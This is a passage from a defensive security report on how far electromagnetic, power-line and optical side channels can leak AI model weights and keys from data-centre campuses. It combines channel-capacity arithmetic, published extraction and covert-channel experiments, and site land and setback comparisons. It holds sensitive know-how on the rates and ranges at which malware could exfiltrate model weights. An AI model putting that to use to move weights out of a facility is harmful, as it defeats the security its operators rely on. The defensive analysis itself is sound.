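A ratio of 0 dB is a sensible limit for a display, because the eavesdropper can use only what the screen happens to emit. But information can still get through below 0 dB, especially when someone has designed the signal for that purpose. Kuhn made an exception for "carefully encoded intentional broadcasts by malicious software", which could benefit more from signal processing than a display's emissions do.

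The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can reliably carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, not in decibels. Over a bandwidth of 1 MHz, the maximum is a million bits per second at a ratio of 0 dB, about 1,400 at −30 dB, and about 1.4 at −60 dB. The maximum rate falls with distance but never reaches zero.

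Whether the first premise of the case for distance is true therefore depends on the secret and the dwell time. The table shows how long various secrets take to leak.

| Secret | At 1 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | under a millisecond |
| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 4.4 hours | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion one-byte parameters | 18,000 years | 18 years | 6.5 days |
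| Terabyte of weights | 250,000 years | 250 years | 3 months |

When a signal is much weaker than the noise, the maximum data rate is almost proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. A signal leaking 1 bit/s can therefore be 30 dB weaker than one leaking 1 kbit/s. In free space, a signal weakens by 30 dB when the distance increases by a factor of 32. If a hidden transmitter could barely send 1 kbit/s to a receiver 100 metres away, it could in theory send 1 bit/s to one 3.2 kilometres away. With a low-frequency magnetic field, the same reduction in data rate would extend the range only to about 320 metres.

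The leak rate a site can tolerate depends on the secret it is protecting. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked for ways to verify international AI agreements by monitoring data centres. For that purpose it was willing to tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak at 5 kbit/s. At the same rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about a twentieth of a second.

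The Shannon–Hartley formula assumes ideal coding and steady noise, so real channels carry data more slowly than it predicts, and accidental leaks probably much more slowly. But an operator that wants to rule out covert channels by distance alone has to plan for the theoretical maximum.

### What happens with thousands of machines

The worked example has only one server. What the rest of the campus adds depends on whether the machines emit related signals.

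Signals from unrelated machines mask one another. The ITU notes that many sources of similar strength, at a sufficient distance, can add up to something close to random noise. With 10,000 equal machines, the signal from any one of them is 40 dB weaker than the rest combined. Moving the receiver further away makes little difference to this ratio, because the signal and the masking noise weaken together. Moving it closer can improve the ratio, since a receiver beside the outermost rack picks up that rack more strongly than the others. Masking does not give complete protection at any distance, because averaging 10,000 repetitions of a signal would recover the 40 dB, and even at a signal-to-noise ratio of −40 dB a 1 MHz channel could carry up to 144 bits per second.

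Machines that send the same signal reinforce one another. In Kuhn's example of two equal waves, the voltage doubles and the power quadruples if the peaks and troughs line up, but the power only doubles on average if the alignment is random. The power from 10,000 equal emitters without phase alignment is therefore 10,000 times that of one emitter, or 40 dB higher. The field strength rises a hundredfold, and so does the range in free space. In a near field that drops by 60 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, the range grows less than fivefold.

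Perfect alignment would add 80 dB, but this seems implausible at 100 MHz because the wavelength is 3 metres and the racks are spread over a whole hall. The 40 dB figure is an average for receivers much further away than the hall is long. Nearer the hall, the closest racks dominate, and the strength of the combined signal varies from spot to spot.

If all 10,000 machines were like the server in the example, the calculated radius would grow from 1.5 to 150 kilometres, even with the building's attenuation included. The curve of the Earth would block the signal to a receiver on the ground well before 150 kilometres, but no operator could buy enough land to rely on free-space loss. To be safe at 120 metres, the operator would need 82 dB of attenuation, compared with 42 dB for a single server. That is close to the 100 dB in the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures.

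Malware on every machine in a cluster could produce this kind of reinforcement, but it is less clear whether it happens by accident. During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results at about the same time, so emissions that follow this rhythm may well add up across the hall. Emissions that carry information about the weights should add up less, because different chips often hold different parts of the model, and chips that hold the same part usually process different data.

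### Why power lines need a separate calculation

The 20 and 60 dB rules describe fields in open space, so they don't apply to signals on a power line, which weaken with each metre of cable and at each transformer or filter. Gabrielson warns that high-frequency signals can cross a transformer onto the utility's line, which may then radiate them like a long antenna. A receiver 5 kilometres from the data hall could be only 10 metres from the line. The noise figures don't apply either, because the ITU excludes noise that reaches a receiver through cables.

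A large site has some natural protection against leaks through its power wiring. Gabrielson notes that, as distance increases, it becomes very difficult to pick out one machine's signal on the wiring of even a medium-sized installation. Size offers less protection if an attacker controls many machines and can vary their power use together. Filters help, but they must pass 60-hertz mains power, and MIRI found that commercial TEMPEST-grade models typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. The operator therefore needs to test the power lines where they leave the campus, whatever radius it has calculated for signals in the air.

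## What experiments have measured

The worked example gave an exclusion radius of 160 metres to 15 kilometres for one server, partly because it assumed that everything the server emits is useful to a spy. Experiments can test that assumption. Researchers have picked up accidental leaks from AI chips at distances from a few millimetres to just over 10 metres, but they have recovered the most valuable secret, the weights, only in part and from no more than a metre away. Signals sent on purpose have travelled much further, in one case hundreds of metres.

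### Recovering a model's weights

Before Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from a graphics processor behind glass, they tested a much easier target, the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. They held a probe over the chip while it ran a tiny image-recognition network and recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer. This took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight on average, whereas an earlier method had needed millions.

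The team then tested an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, and later 100 centimetres away with glass in between. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the model generated produced an easily visible burst in the signal, so a listener could count the tokens. Using 300,000 recordings, the team also measured a change in the signal when they altered a single weight.

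Working out the value of a weight was much harder. The team picked one weight in each of three matrices and assumed the attacker already knew the model's input text and the seven weights that the chip combines with the target weight. That left 5,106 possible values. At 100 centimetres, they made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the recordings for each input. They then ranked the possible values by how well each fitted the signal. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. At 25 centimetres without the glass, half as many recordings gave better results.

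Information about weights does travel a metre through the air, but Horvath and colleagues describe exploiting the leak as "not yet practical". They estimate that an attacker who didn't know the other seven weights could need up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. They also note that many companies adapt a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, and a thief would need only that subset. This shortcut wouldn't work against a company that trains its own model from scratch.

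Distance makes the task much slower. In free space, a signal is 14,400 times less powerful at 120 metres than at 1 metre, and averaging makes up for that only if the number of recordings grows by the same factor, from 2 million to 29 billion. At 100 recordings a second, they would take nine years. An antenna with 16 dB more gain would cut that to about 12 weeks, and a hidden receiver could plausibly stay in place that long. But the spy would still have only ranked guesses that depend on knowing other weights, and would need the model to process the same known inputs millions of times.

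### Recovering a model's structure

A model's architecture is easier to recover from a distance than its weights. Each type of layer uses the chip's processor and memory in its own pattern, and that pattern lasts far longer than the tiny change a single weight makes.

The first experiments needed a sensor inside or against the machine. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and reconstructed the full structure of large image-recognition networks. The signal depended on the kind of operation the card was performing, not on the numbers involved, so it revealed a network's design but not its weights. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, held a probe above the chip of a Jetson Nano, an older relative of the Orin. A single recording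 was enough for them to tell which of 15 well-known networks the chip was running.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues put an antenna 2 metres from a computer running a neural network on an RTX 2080 graphics card. They could identify most of the network's main layers by eye from the recorded signal, and estimate settings such as the size of the filters a layer applies to an image. This also worked through a 16-centimetre drywall partition. The layers became indistinguishable when the network processed very small images, and the method could not recover any weights.

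*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest distance so far, using a system called ModelSpy. The team tested it on five consumer graphics cards with 260 networks that were new to the system. ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of the signal with the correct type of layer and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. When the team moved the receiver farther from one of the cards, layer accuracy was about 87% at 5 metres and 42% at 7 metres. They give the working range as 6 metres. A concrete wall made almost no difference to layer accuracy, which was 96% with the receiver in the next room.

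The signal weakens by only about 3 dB between 5 and 7 metres, so a modest improvement in the receiver could add a lot of range. In a preliminary test with a larger antenna, ModelSpy worked from more than 10 metres away. Its recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average. Averaging 400 of them could in theory extend the range from 6 to 120 metres, and would require less than a minute of signal. In practice the recordings would not align so well, but guards still could not rely on finding a receiver in time to protect a model's structure.

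ModelSpy has trouble with unconventional model designs that were not in its training data, and the unconventional parts are presumably what a rival company would most like to know.

### Words, workloads and older machines

Alhalawani and colleagues, who experimented on a language model running on a Raspberry Pi, also tried to identify words that their system had never been trained on. The correct word was among the system's top 100 guesses in 67% of cases, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That is far better than chance but not enough to read a conversation. The team fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 megahertz, which gave them more data for each word.

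Experiments on the chips that AI companies use in data centres are rare. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They wanted to help inspectors check compliance with AI agreements, so they assumed the inspectors could reach the hardware. From five-second recordings, their system identified with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. This held for models that were new to the system.

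Most of the useful signal from the H200 was below about 20 kilohertz. At those frequencies, the magnetic field in the air is about 125 dB weaker at 120 metres than at 1 metre, so a sensor on neighbouring land is unlikely to pick up anything from one chip. The power line is a bigger concern, because filters tend to let those frequencies through. If thousands of chips train in step, an eavesdropper on the line might learn when a training run starts and stops, though that is much less valuable than the model itself.

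| Experiment | Year | Target | Distance | Obstacle | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | 2021 | Graphics cards | A few mm from the power cable | None | Network structure |
| Liang and colleagues | 2022 | RTX 2080 | 2 m | None, then 16 cm of drywall | Most layers and some settings |
| Horváth and colleagues | 2024 | Jetson Nano | Just above the chip | None | Which of 15 known networks was running |
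| Horvath and colleagues | 2026 | RTX 4090 | 1 m | Glass | Ranked guesses for single weights |
| Xiao and colleagues (ModelSpy) | 2026 | Consumer graphics cards | 6 m | None | Layers and their settings |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | 2026 | Raspberry Pi 5 | Against the board | None | Some output words and the gist of prompts |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 2026 | H200 | Around the power cable | None | Type of workload |

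Researchers have recovered data from older machines at greater distances. According to *Side Channels*, Hans-Georg Wolf recovered card and PIN data from a cash machine 8 metres away, and Markus Kuhn reconstructed the screen of a Toshiba laptop several rooms away, through three plasterboard walls. Kuhn averaged 12 frames, which took 160 milliseconds. The Dutch voting machine leaked information that could be picked up several tens of metres away.

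The information leaked by these machines was simpler than model weights. A screen sends out the same picture dozens of times a second, and a vote is a choice from a short list. An AI chip performs a huge number of different calculations each second, so the greater distances measured for screens and voting machines don't mean that weights would leak as far.

### Covert channels

Malware can shape its signal to suit a distant receiver. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) demonstrated a channel called MagWhisper on three consumer graphics cards. It sent 133 bits per second with an error rate below 1.2%. At that speed, leaking a 256-bit key would take about two seconds, and leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take about 130 years.

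MagWhisper's magnetic signal reached only 35 centimetres, but it passed through walls and worked even when the sending computer was inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The same program also produced a radio signal that carried data at the same rate over 14 metres with fewer than 0.7% of bits wrong, though shielding can block it.

Distance and shielding each help where the other is weak. If the magnetic field drops by 60 dB with each tenfold increase in distance, the magnetic channel could carry only about one bit every eight years at 20 metres. Even a small controlled area would make it useless, unless nearby cables or metalwork carried the signal further.

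Distance protects much less against the radio version. In free space, with ideal coding and the same receiver, a rate of 133 bits per second at 14 metres would fall to about 1.8 bits per second at 120 metres, which is still enough to send a key in less than two and a half minutes. At 1,200 metres, sending a key would take about four hours. Real channels would be slower, and flat ground could weaken the signal a great deal, but a receiver could easily stay in place for longer than four hours.

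In *When LoRa Meets EMR* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues decoded deliberate signals from ordinary laptops, desktops and servers hundreds of metres away. They reported about 20 times the range of earlier radio channels at the same data rate. The signals also passed through shielding previously considered sufficient, which is a reason for operators to test their shielding rather than rely on its specification.

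Other channels give up range for speed. In *BitJabber* (2020), Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos reached 300,000 bits per second with an error rate below 1%, and showed that their signal could pass through concrete walls up to 15 centimetres thick. A terabyte of weights would still take about 10 months at the top speed, which is short enough to matter if a receiver could stay hidden beside the building that long. A company's smaller models might leak in weeks.

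Light can carry data too. Many security cameras light dark scenes with infrared, which people cannot see but other cameras can. In *aIR-Jumper* (2017), Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici used malware on such cameras to send 20 bits per second per camera to a receiver tens of metres away. They could also send commands to the cameras at more than 100 bits per second, from hundreds of metres to kilometres away.

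This is a problem for a site that relies on distance, because its perimeter cameras are already at the edge of the land. A point tens of metres from one may be well inside a neighbour's field, however far away the data halls are. The defence is to keep the camera network completely separate from any machine that holds secrets. The same applies to other lights visible from outside, such as the disk-drive light that researchers have read from a drone.

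| Channel | Year | Distance | Obstacle | Data rate | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound between two computers | 2013 | 19.7 m | None reported | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds |
| AirHopper, radio to a mobile phone | 2014 | 7 m | None reported | 480 bit/s | 0.5 seconds |
| aIR-Jumper, infrared lights | 2017 | Tens of metres | Needs a clear view | 20 bit/s per camera | 13 seconds |
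| MagWhisper, magnetic | 2026 | 35 cm | Walls | 133 bit/s | 2 seconds |
| MagWhisper, radio | 2026 | 14 m | None reported | 133 bit/s | 2 seconds |

The ultrasound result probably matters least at a campus. It relied on speakers and microphones, which servers don't normally have, and a data hall is full of loud fans.

### How a campus differs from a laboratory

Nearly all these experiments tested one machine at a time, usually consumer hardware in an office or laboratory. The researchers also made their targets easier to read. Horváth and colleagues ran the Jetson Nano's graphics processor at only 76 megahertz, and the tests on the RTX 4090 depended on repeating the same inputs hundreds of times. A commercial AI service processes different text from many users at once, and its operator has no reason to slow the chips.

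Metal should also shorten the range. Data-centre chips sit in steel cases, inside racks, inside a building, while some of the tests used a desktop computer with a glass panel or no panel. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop weights from leaking over a distance. But an ordinary server case has gaps for air and cables, so it is not a proper shield.

Large models are also harder to spy on because operators split them across many chips. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ModelSpy could use several antennas to separate the chips' signals, but they have not tested this. To separate two racks a metre apart at 5 gigahertz from 120 metres away, a single antenna would need to be about 7 metres wide, which would make it hard to hide. Signals from other machines in the hall would also help to mask those from each chip.

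A spy would have some advantages over the researchers. A foreign intelligence service can afford better receivers than a university and can leave them in place for months. It can also practise on the same hardware as its target. This made a big difference to ModelSpy, whose layer accuracy averaged only 70.5% when Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of graphics card and tested it on another. A spy can train on any data-centre chip it can buy, but this would be harder if the target company designs its own chips and doesn't sell them.

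The lower radio noise at a rural site would probably help the spy only a little at these frequencies. Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy in offices with ordinary electronic interference, and it still worked. A busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the computer cut layer accuracy from 97% to 88%, but at 2 metres it had almost no effect. The campus's own wireless equipment is therefore unlikely to mask the leaks.

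For accidental leaks, the obstacles at a campus probably outweigh the spy's advantages, especially when the target is the model weights. Covert channels are more favorable to the spy, since malware can send a key repeatedly and run on many machines in sync.

Published distances are also a poor guide to the maximum, because they show where a particular team's equipment could no longer detect the signal, not where the signal ended. An operator could learn more by running a known workload on one rack, and then on its whole hall, while a specialist team tries to recognise it from the fence and the nearest public road. The operator should repeat the test with a harmless deliberate signal, since a hall that passes the first test could easily fail the second.

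## How much land campuses have and how much they would need

A leak test at the fence helps only if the operator can move the fence or the halls when the result is bad. The land needed for this depends on the exclusion radius and the shape of the campus.

### The area formula

Suppose the data halls form a rectangular block with sides a and b, and the operator wants a margin R on every side. The land needed is

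area = ab + 2R(a + b) + πR²

The first term is the area of the block, the second is that of the strips along its four sides, and the third is that of the quarter-circles at its four corners, which together make one full circle.

The table uses a block of 500 by 1,000 metres, roughly enough for a gigawatt of data halls and the equipment between them. The margins are the distances used in the TEMPEST zone ratings, and the areas are rounded and given in acres.

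| Margin | Block | Strips | Corners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 124 | 15 | 0.3 | 139 |
| 120 m | 124 | 89 | 11 | 224 |
| 1,200 m | 124 | 890 | 1,118 | 2,131 |

A 20-metre margin adds only 12% to the land under the block. With a 1,200-metre margin, the block takes up 6% of the site, and the rounded corners alone take up more than half. Plots rarely have rounded corners, so a real site would be larger. A rectangle with a 1,200-metre margin on every side of the block covers 2,436 acres. The worst case in the earlier worked example, a radius of 15 kilometres for one server, would take about 186,000 acres.

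Long margins suit very large campuses better than small ones. If the operator doubles the block to 1,000 metres square, the land needed for a 120-metre margin rises by 68%, to 377 acres. For a 1,200-metre margin it rises by only 20%, to 2,551 acres. Scattering the halls has the opposite effect, because the block must then include the gaps between them.

### Why total acreage can mislead

The formula assumes that the block stands in the middle of the site. If the operator of the 2,436-acre rectangle builds 60 metres from one fence, perhaps to be near a road or a power line, the opposite fence is 2,340 metres away, but a spy can choose to stand at the nearer one. A 172-acre site would give the same 60 metres on every side.

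Developers do build off-centre. The 2023 plan for Microsoft's first campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, put construction on the southern 215 acres of a 300-acre property, according to Data Center Dynamics. The spare land to the north adds no distance on the southern side. Microsoft also planned a 30-foot wall at the southeastern end.

### What the site plans show

Google's planned campus in Van Buren Township, Michigan, has an unusually detailed public plan. The site is near Detroit's airport and more suburban than rural, but it will draw a gigawatt. House (2026) reported in *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* that the township approved the final plan on 14 October 2026. The distances below come from a planner's review of the preliminary plan, in Van Buren Township's *Planning Commission Agenda* (2026), so the final distances may differ.

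The site covers 282 acres, and the three data halls stand on about 21 of them. One hall comes within 103 feet (31 metres) of the northern property line and within 220 feet (67 metres) of the line along Haggerty Road. The smallest hall has 451 metres of the site's land to its west but only 34 metres to its south.

The planner measured from the edge of the equipment yards, which hold the generators, chillers, cooling towers and water tanks around each hall. The racks are further in, but the yard edge is a sensible starting point because cables and pipes between the yard and the hall can carry signals outwards.

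Even if guards could search the whole site, the hall nearest the northern line would have only 31 metres of inspectable space on that side. Most commercial equipment needs 120 metres.

Related Digital is building a campus for Oracle in Saline Township, also in Michigan. Related Digital's *Saline Township* describes three single-storey halls of 550,000 square feet each and a capacity of over a gigawatt. Together, the halls would cover about 38 acres. The company agreed to buy 575 acres in the township and planned to develop about 250 of them, according to The Sun Times News, with another 500 acres in Bridgewater Township.

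A court settlement requires all buildings and car parks at Saline to be at least 75 feet (23 metres) from the property boundaries and from Michigan Avenue, according to Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*. This legal minimum is the only distance available for Saline, and the halls may be much further back. The settlement also requires the construction plans to match the approved site plan, so an operator that wants its halls in the middle of the site has to decide this before it applies for permission.

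Vantage Data Centers is planning four buildings in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that will use 1.3 gigawatts (The Daily Reporter, 2025). The site is 672 acres. Ziehm's *Vantage initially plans four buildings totalling 2.6M square feet* describes a triangular layout, with the two largest halls on the south and east sides and the two smaller ones on the north and northwest. This ring of halls puts much of the open land in the middle, where it does not widen the margin between the halls and the site boundary. Ozaukee Press' *Commission expands Port data center work hours* places the site between a motorway and a public trail, with roads to the north and south.

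The first campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity on 875 acres, according to CoStar News' *Nation's first Stargate data center in West Texas is already in expansion* (2025).

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is much larger. The original plan was for 4 million square feet on 2,250 acres, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* that Meta has since bought about 1,400 acres next door. The campus is now due to reach nearly 10 million square feet and 5 gigawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

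The table compares these sites with the formula. The "best possible margin" is the distance the operator could keep clear on every side if the site had the ideal shape and the halls stood in the middle. It assumes the halls occupy a block of 500 by 1,000 metres, or 1,000 by 1,250 metres for Hyperion.

| Campus | Power | Site | Building floor area | Best possible margin | Shortest stated distance |
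|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Buren | 1 GW | 282 acres | 1.5 million sq ft | 180 m | 31 m, equipment yard to property line |
| Saline | Over 1 GW | 575 acres | 1.65 million sq ft (halls only) | 420 m | At least 23 m, building to property line |
| Port Washington | 1.3 GW | 672 acres | 2.56 million sq ft | 490 m | None |
| Abilene | 1.2 GW | 875 acres | None stated | 620 m | None |
| Hyperion | 5 GW | About 3,650 acres | Nearly 10 million sq ft | 1,480 m | None |

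All five sites have enough land for a 120-metre margin, though an awkwardly shaped plot could make it hard to achieve. At Van Buren, the developer's layout leaves less than half the distance that the acreage would allow. Wetlands may be part of the reason. Planet Detroit (2026) reports that the developer plans to fill in 10 acres of them and leave 130 acres of the site undeveloped.

Only Hyperion has enough land for a 1,200-metre margin, and its halls would have to stay well away from the edges. *In Rural Louisiana, Meta's New Data Center Promises Growth* (Reese Anderson, Sierra Club, 2025) places the original Hyperion site between an elementary school and farmland. A gigawatt campus on a few hundred acres would need several times its present land, or control over how its neighbours use theirs.

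### Federal land

The US government owns some of the few sites where a margin of several kilometres is conceivable. It has chosen four Department of Energy sites for AI campuses, where companies would lease land. At Idaho National Laboratory, officials have identified about 44,000 acres, according to the department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. If that land were one compact piece, a 500 by 1,000 metre block at its centre would have a margin of about 7 kilometres.

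Some of the other sites have less room. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* reports that the government is offering ten tracts totalling 3,103 acres at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A tract of average size would allow about 200 metres on every side of the campus. The neighbour would often be the federal government, which could keep strangers out more easily than a farmer could, but the operator would depend on the government to do it.

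These land offers specify acreages but not building layouts, so a company that leases a tract in Idaho could still put its halls beside a public road.

The US is considering 17 campuses on public land, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. Much American public land is open to hikers and hunters, so an operator there would need to check whether its lease lets it exclude them.

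### What zoning setbacks are for

Local governments already require some distance around data centres, called a setback. Setbacks are typically 200 to 500 feet (61 to 152 metres) from residential property, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo) guide *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026). NACo explains that data centres operate more like factories, though they may look like offices.

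Setbacks are mostly meant to limit noise and visual impact. The City of Linn Valley presents its draft rule as a noise measure. It would require 500 feet (152 metres) between a data centre and the nearest homes, or 1,000 feet (305 metres) for large facilities. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants data centres kept at least half a mile (805 metres) from residential property to limit noise and air pollution.

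A 500-foot (150-metre) setback is wider than the 120-metre zone, but it usually applies only on the sides that face homes. In August 2026 Fort Worth approved a data centre on condition that homes would be 300 feet away, up from 150 (Lopez, 2026, *Fort Worth OKs $10B data center site plan with more green space*). Such a rule doesn't require the campus to own the land in between, so part of it could be a road or another company's car park, either of which a spy could use.

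Rules that measure from every property line are more useful for security, since they leave the operator with a strip of its own land on every side. Albemarle County's *Read the Draft Ordinance* would require setbacks of 200 feet from all lot lines outside its special data-centre district, and 500 feet from its rural zone. In Van Buren, the light-industrial rules start at 50 feet for a front yard and 40 for a side yard, and add a foot for every foot of building height above 30. The township's planner noted that the commission has to approve a plan for a permitted use if it meets the written standards. Any wider margin there would therefore be the operator's choice.

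Some setbacks can be reduced. Sangamon County's *Data Centers*, a set of rules from Illinois, requires a data centre more than 25 feet tall to stand at least 30 times its height from any home. A 46-foot hall, like one at Van Buren, would have to be 1,380 feet (421 metres) away, but the homeowner can sign a waiver that cuts the distance to 200 feet (61 metres). Setbacks between data centres that share a special district can also be smaller, according to NACo. The nearest neighbour may then be a rival AI company, whose racks and antennas would make a receiver very hard to notice.

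Noise limits don't guarantee distance either. The Saline settlement allows 55 decibels at the property line. A developer could meet a limit like that with quieter fans or a sound wall, neither of which is designed to stop radio signals.

### What occupies the margin

The land between the halls and the fence is rarely empty. At Van Buren, the southwest corner is to have a substation for DTE, the local electricity company, with room to expand. Three stormwater tanks, each 12 feet high, will stand along Haggerty Road.

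Local planning rules also add features that a security officer would probably leave out. To hide the campus from passers-by, the Haggerty Road frontage will have a bank of earth 125 feet wide and 15 feet high, planted with 98 trees and 561 shrubs. The bank may block some signals to a receiver at ground level, but the hall behind it is much taller, at 46 feet. The planting also offers hundreds of places to hide a small receiver, and the bank makes it harder for guards at the hall to see the road. The plan includes a new public pavement on the campus side of Haggerty Road, because the township requires one along major streets.

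Other sites keep part of their margin natural or farmed. Vantage intends to develop about 500 of its 672 acres permanently and plant the rest with native grasses and trees, according to the City of Port Washington. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that the developers at Saline plan to preserve 750 acres of open land. Some of it is to remain in agricultural use, so farm workers and their machinery will presumably need access.

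Power equipment can take up a lot of space. The Saline plans included an 80,000-square-foot building for nine generators, and an earlier, larger plan for Port Washington had up to five substations and possibly a central utility plant, according to The Daily Reporter (2025). Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that one of the developers in Abilene expected to employ turbine plant operators. Staff and contractors enter and leave these areas throughout the life of the campus.

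Construction is harder to manage because it puts many temporary workers beside halls already running. Abilene had over 1,000 construction workers on site in January 2025. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives a construction schedule of February 2026 to April 2027 for the campus's ninth building, a single-storey hall of about 738,000 square feet on the south side of the developed site. If the building site starts 40 metres from a running hall, the operator should assume a 40-metre margin on that side until the work ends, unless guards search the building site as thoroughly as the rest of the campus.

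It may be unclear which company would employ those guards. According to Baxtel, a directory of data centres, Lancium owns the Abilene campus, Crusoe built the first eight halls and leases them to Oracle, and Oracle runs the computers for OpenAI. OpenAI has the most to lose from a leaked model but does not own the land. At Saline, the settlement provides for a condominium development, which can divide a site among different owners, so a new property line could run well inside the outer fence.

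Growth can remove the margin permanently, because a company would like to build its next hall on spare land beside a working substation. If an operator with a 1,200-metre margin adds a row of halls 300 metres deep on one side, the margin there falls to 900 metres, and the operator may have to shield the new halls to make up the difference. An operator that relies on open land for security therefore needs to set the minimum distance from the outermost rack to the boundary before it plans the next phase.

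## Neighbouring land, public roads and vehicles

Even with an ideal layout, four of the five campuses in the comparison would have someone else's land within 1,200 metres of their halls. If the exclusion radius extends past the fence, the second premise, that the operator controls the ground, depends on neighbours, road authorities and passing drivers.

### A barn compared with a van

A person who wants to run a receiver outside the fence can put it in a building or a vehicle.

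| | Neighbouring building | Vehicle on a public road |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fixed by where the building stands | The nearest point of the road |
| Antenna | Several metres wide, and possibly high up | Small, and about 2 metres above the ground |
| Power supply | Mains electricity | Battery or engine |
| Dwell time | Months or years | Minutes or hours, perhaps days |
| Risk of notice | Low, though a purchase leaves a record | Higher, though the driver can leave at once |

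Kuhn assumed an antenna with 16 dB of gain, small enough for a vehicle. At the same frequency, an antenna four times as wide and four times as tall could add about 12 dB, which quadruples the range in free space. The 7-metre antenna needed to tell two adjacent racks apart from 120 metres away would fit in a large wooden barn but not in a van. A building can also raise the antenna. In the worked example, raising it to 20 metres, the height of many grain silos, more than tripled the range over flat ground.

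Power supply limits the use of equipment in a vehicle less than it once did. A one-kilowatt-hour battery can run equipment that draws 100 watts for ten hours, but the 60 kilowatt-hours in a typical electric car would run it for 25 days.

Dwell time makes the biggest difference. A year is about 1,100 times as long as an eight-hour stop, so averaging a repeating signal over the year could in theory add 30 dB, enough to multiply the free-space range by 32. This works only if the recordings are aligned and the secret stays the same. An operator can remove most of the barn's advantage for stealing keys by changing them every day, but it can't change a finished model's weights in the same way.

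A building is therefore the greater danger to weights, while a vehicle may be enough for a key.

### The car in The Hague

In April 2018, Russian military intelligence officers parked a car containing receiving equipment beside the offices of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), a reprint of the Dutch government's statement, four officers arrived on diplomatic passports, hired a car and left it in the car park of a neighbouring Marriott hotel. The equipment was in the boot, with its antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf, and it was running when Dutch intelligence intervened on 13 April.

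The Independent reported from the Dutch investigation that the officers had spent the previous two days looking over the site. They photographed the building from many angles, including from inside the hotel, and at some point went shopping for a large battery.

The operation targeted Wi-Fi rather than compromising emanations. The Dutch defence minister's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), describes equipment to "intercept and manipulate wifi traffic". Wi-Fi is far easier to receive than an accidental leak because a router may transmit up to about 100 milliwatts, at least 400,000 times the peak power leaking from the displays in Kuhn's paper. A campus that followed the SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices would have no Wi-Fi for such a car to intercept.

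The case is still useful evidence of the risks spies will take. Russia sent four officers to a hotel car park, which is much less frightening than the military bases the US Air Force had in mind. The Dutch investigation found that the equipment had also been active in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, so the Russians had evidently used it abroad and kept it.

Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation with support from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and from Britain. A campus's own guards would have no such help unless a government chose to warn them. The Dutch also had the authority to act on land that did not belong to the OPCW. They escorted the officers out of the country the same day and kept their equipment.

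### What each right over land allows

An operator can get some control over a neighbour's land without a government's help. Under the definition of inspectable space, the test is whether the operator's guards may enter the land, search it, and take a receiver away. US property law varies by state, but the broad differences are as follows.

| Instrument | Right to inspect | Right to remove equipment |
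|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Yes, unless a tenant has possession | Yes, with the same exception |
| Lease to the operator | Yes, while the lease lasts | Usually, except for the landlord's property |
| Easement | Only if the deed grants it | Only if the deed grants it |
| Restrictive covenant | No, unless the parties add it | No, but a court can order removal |
| Review of foreign buyers | None for the operator | None for the operator |

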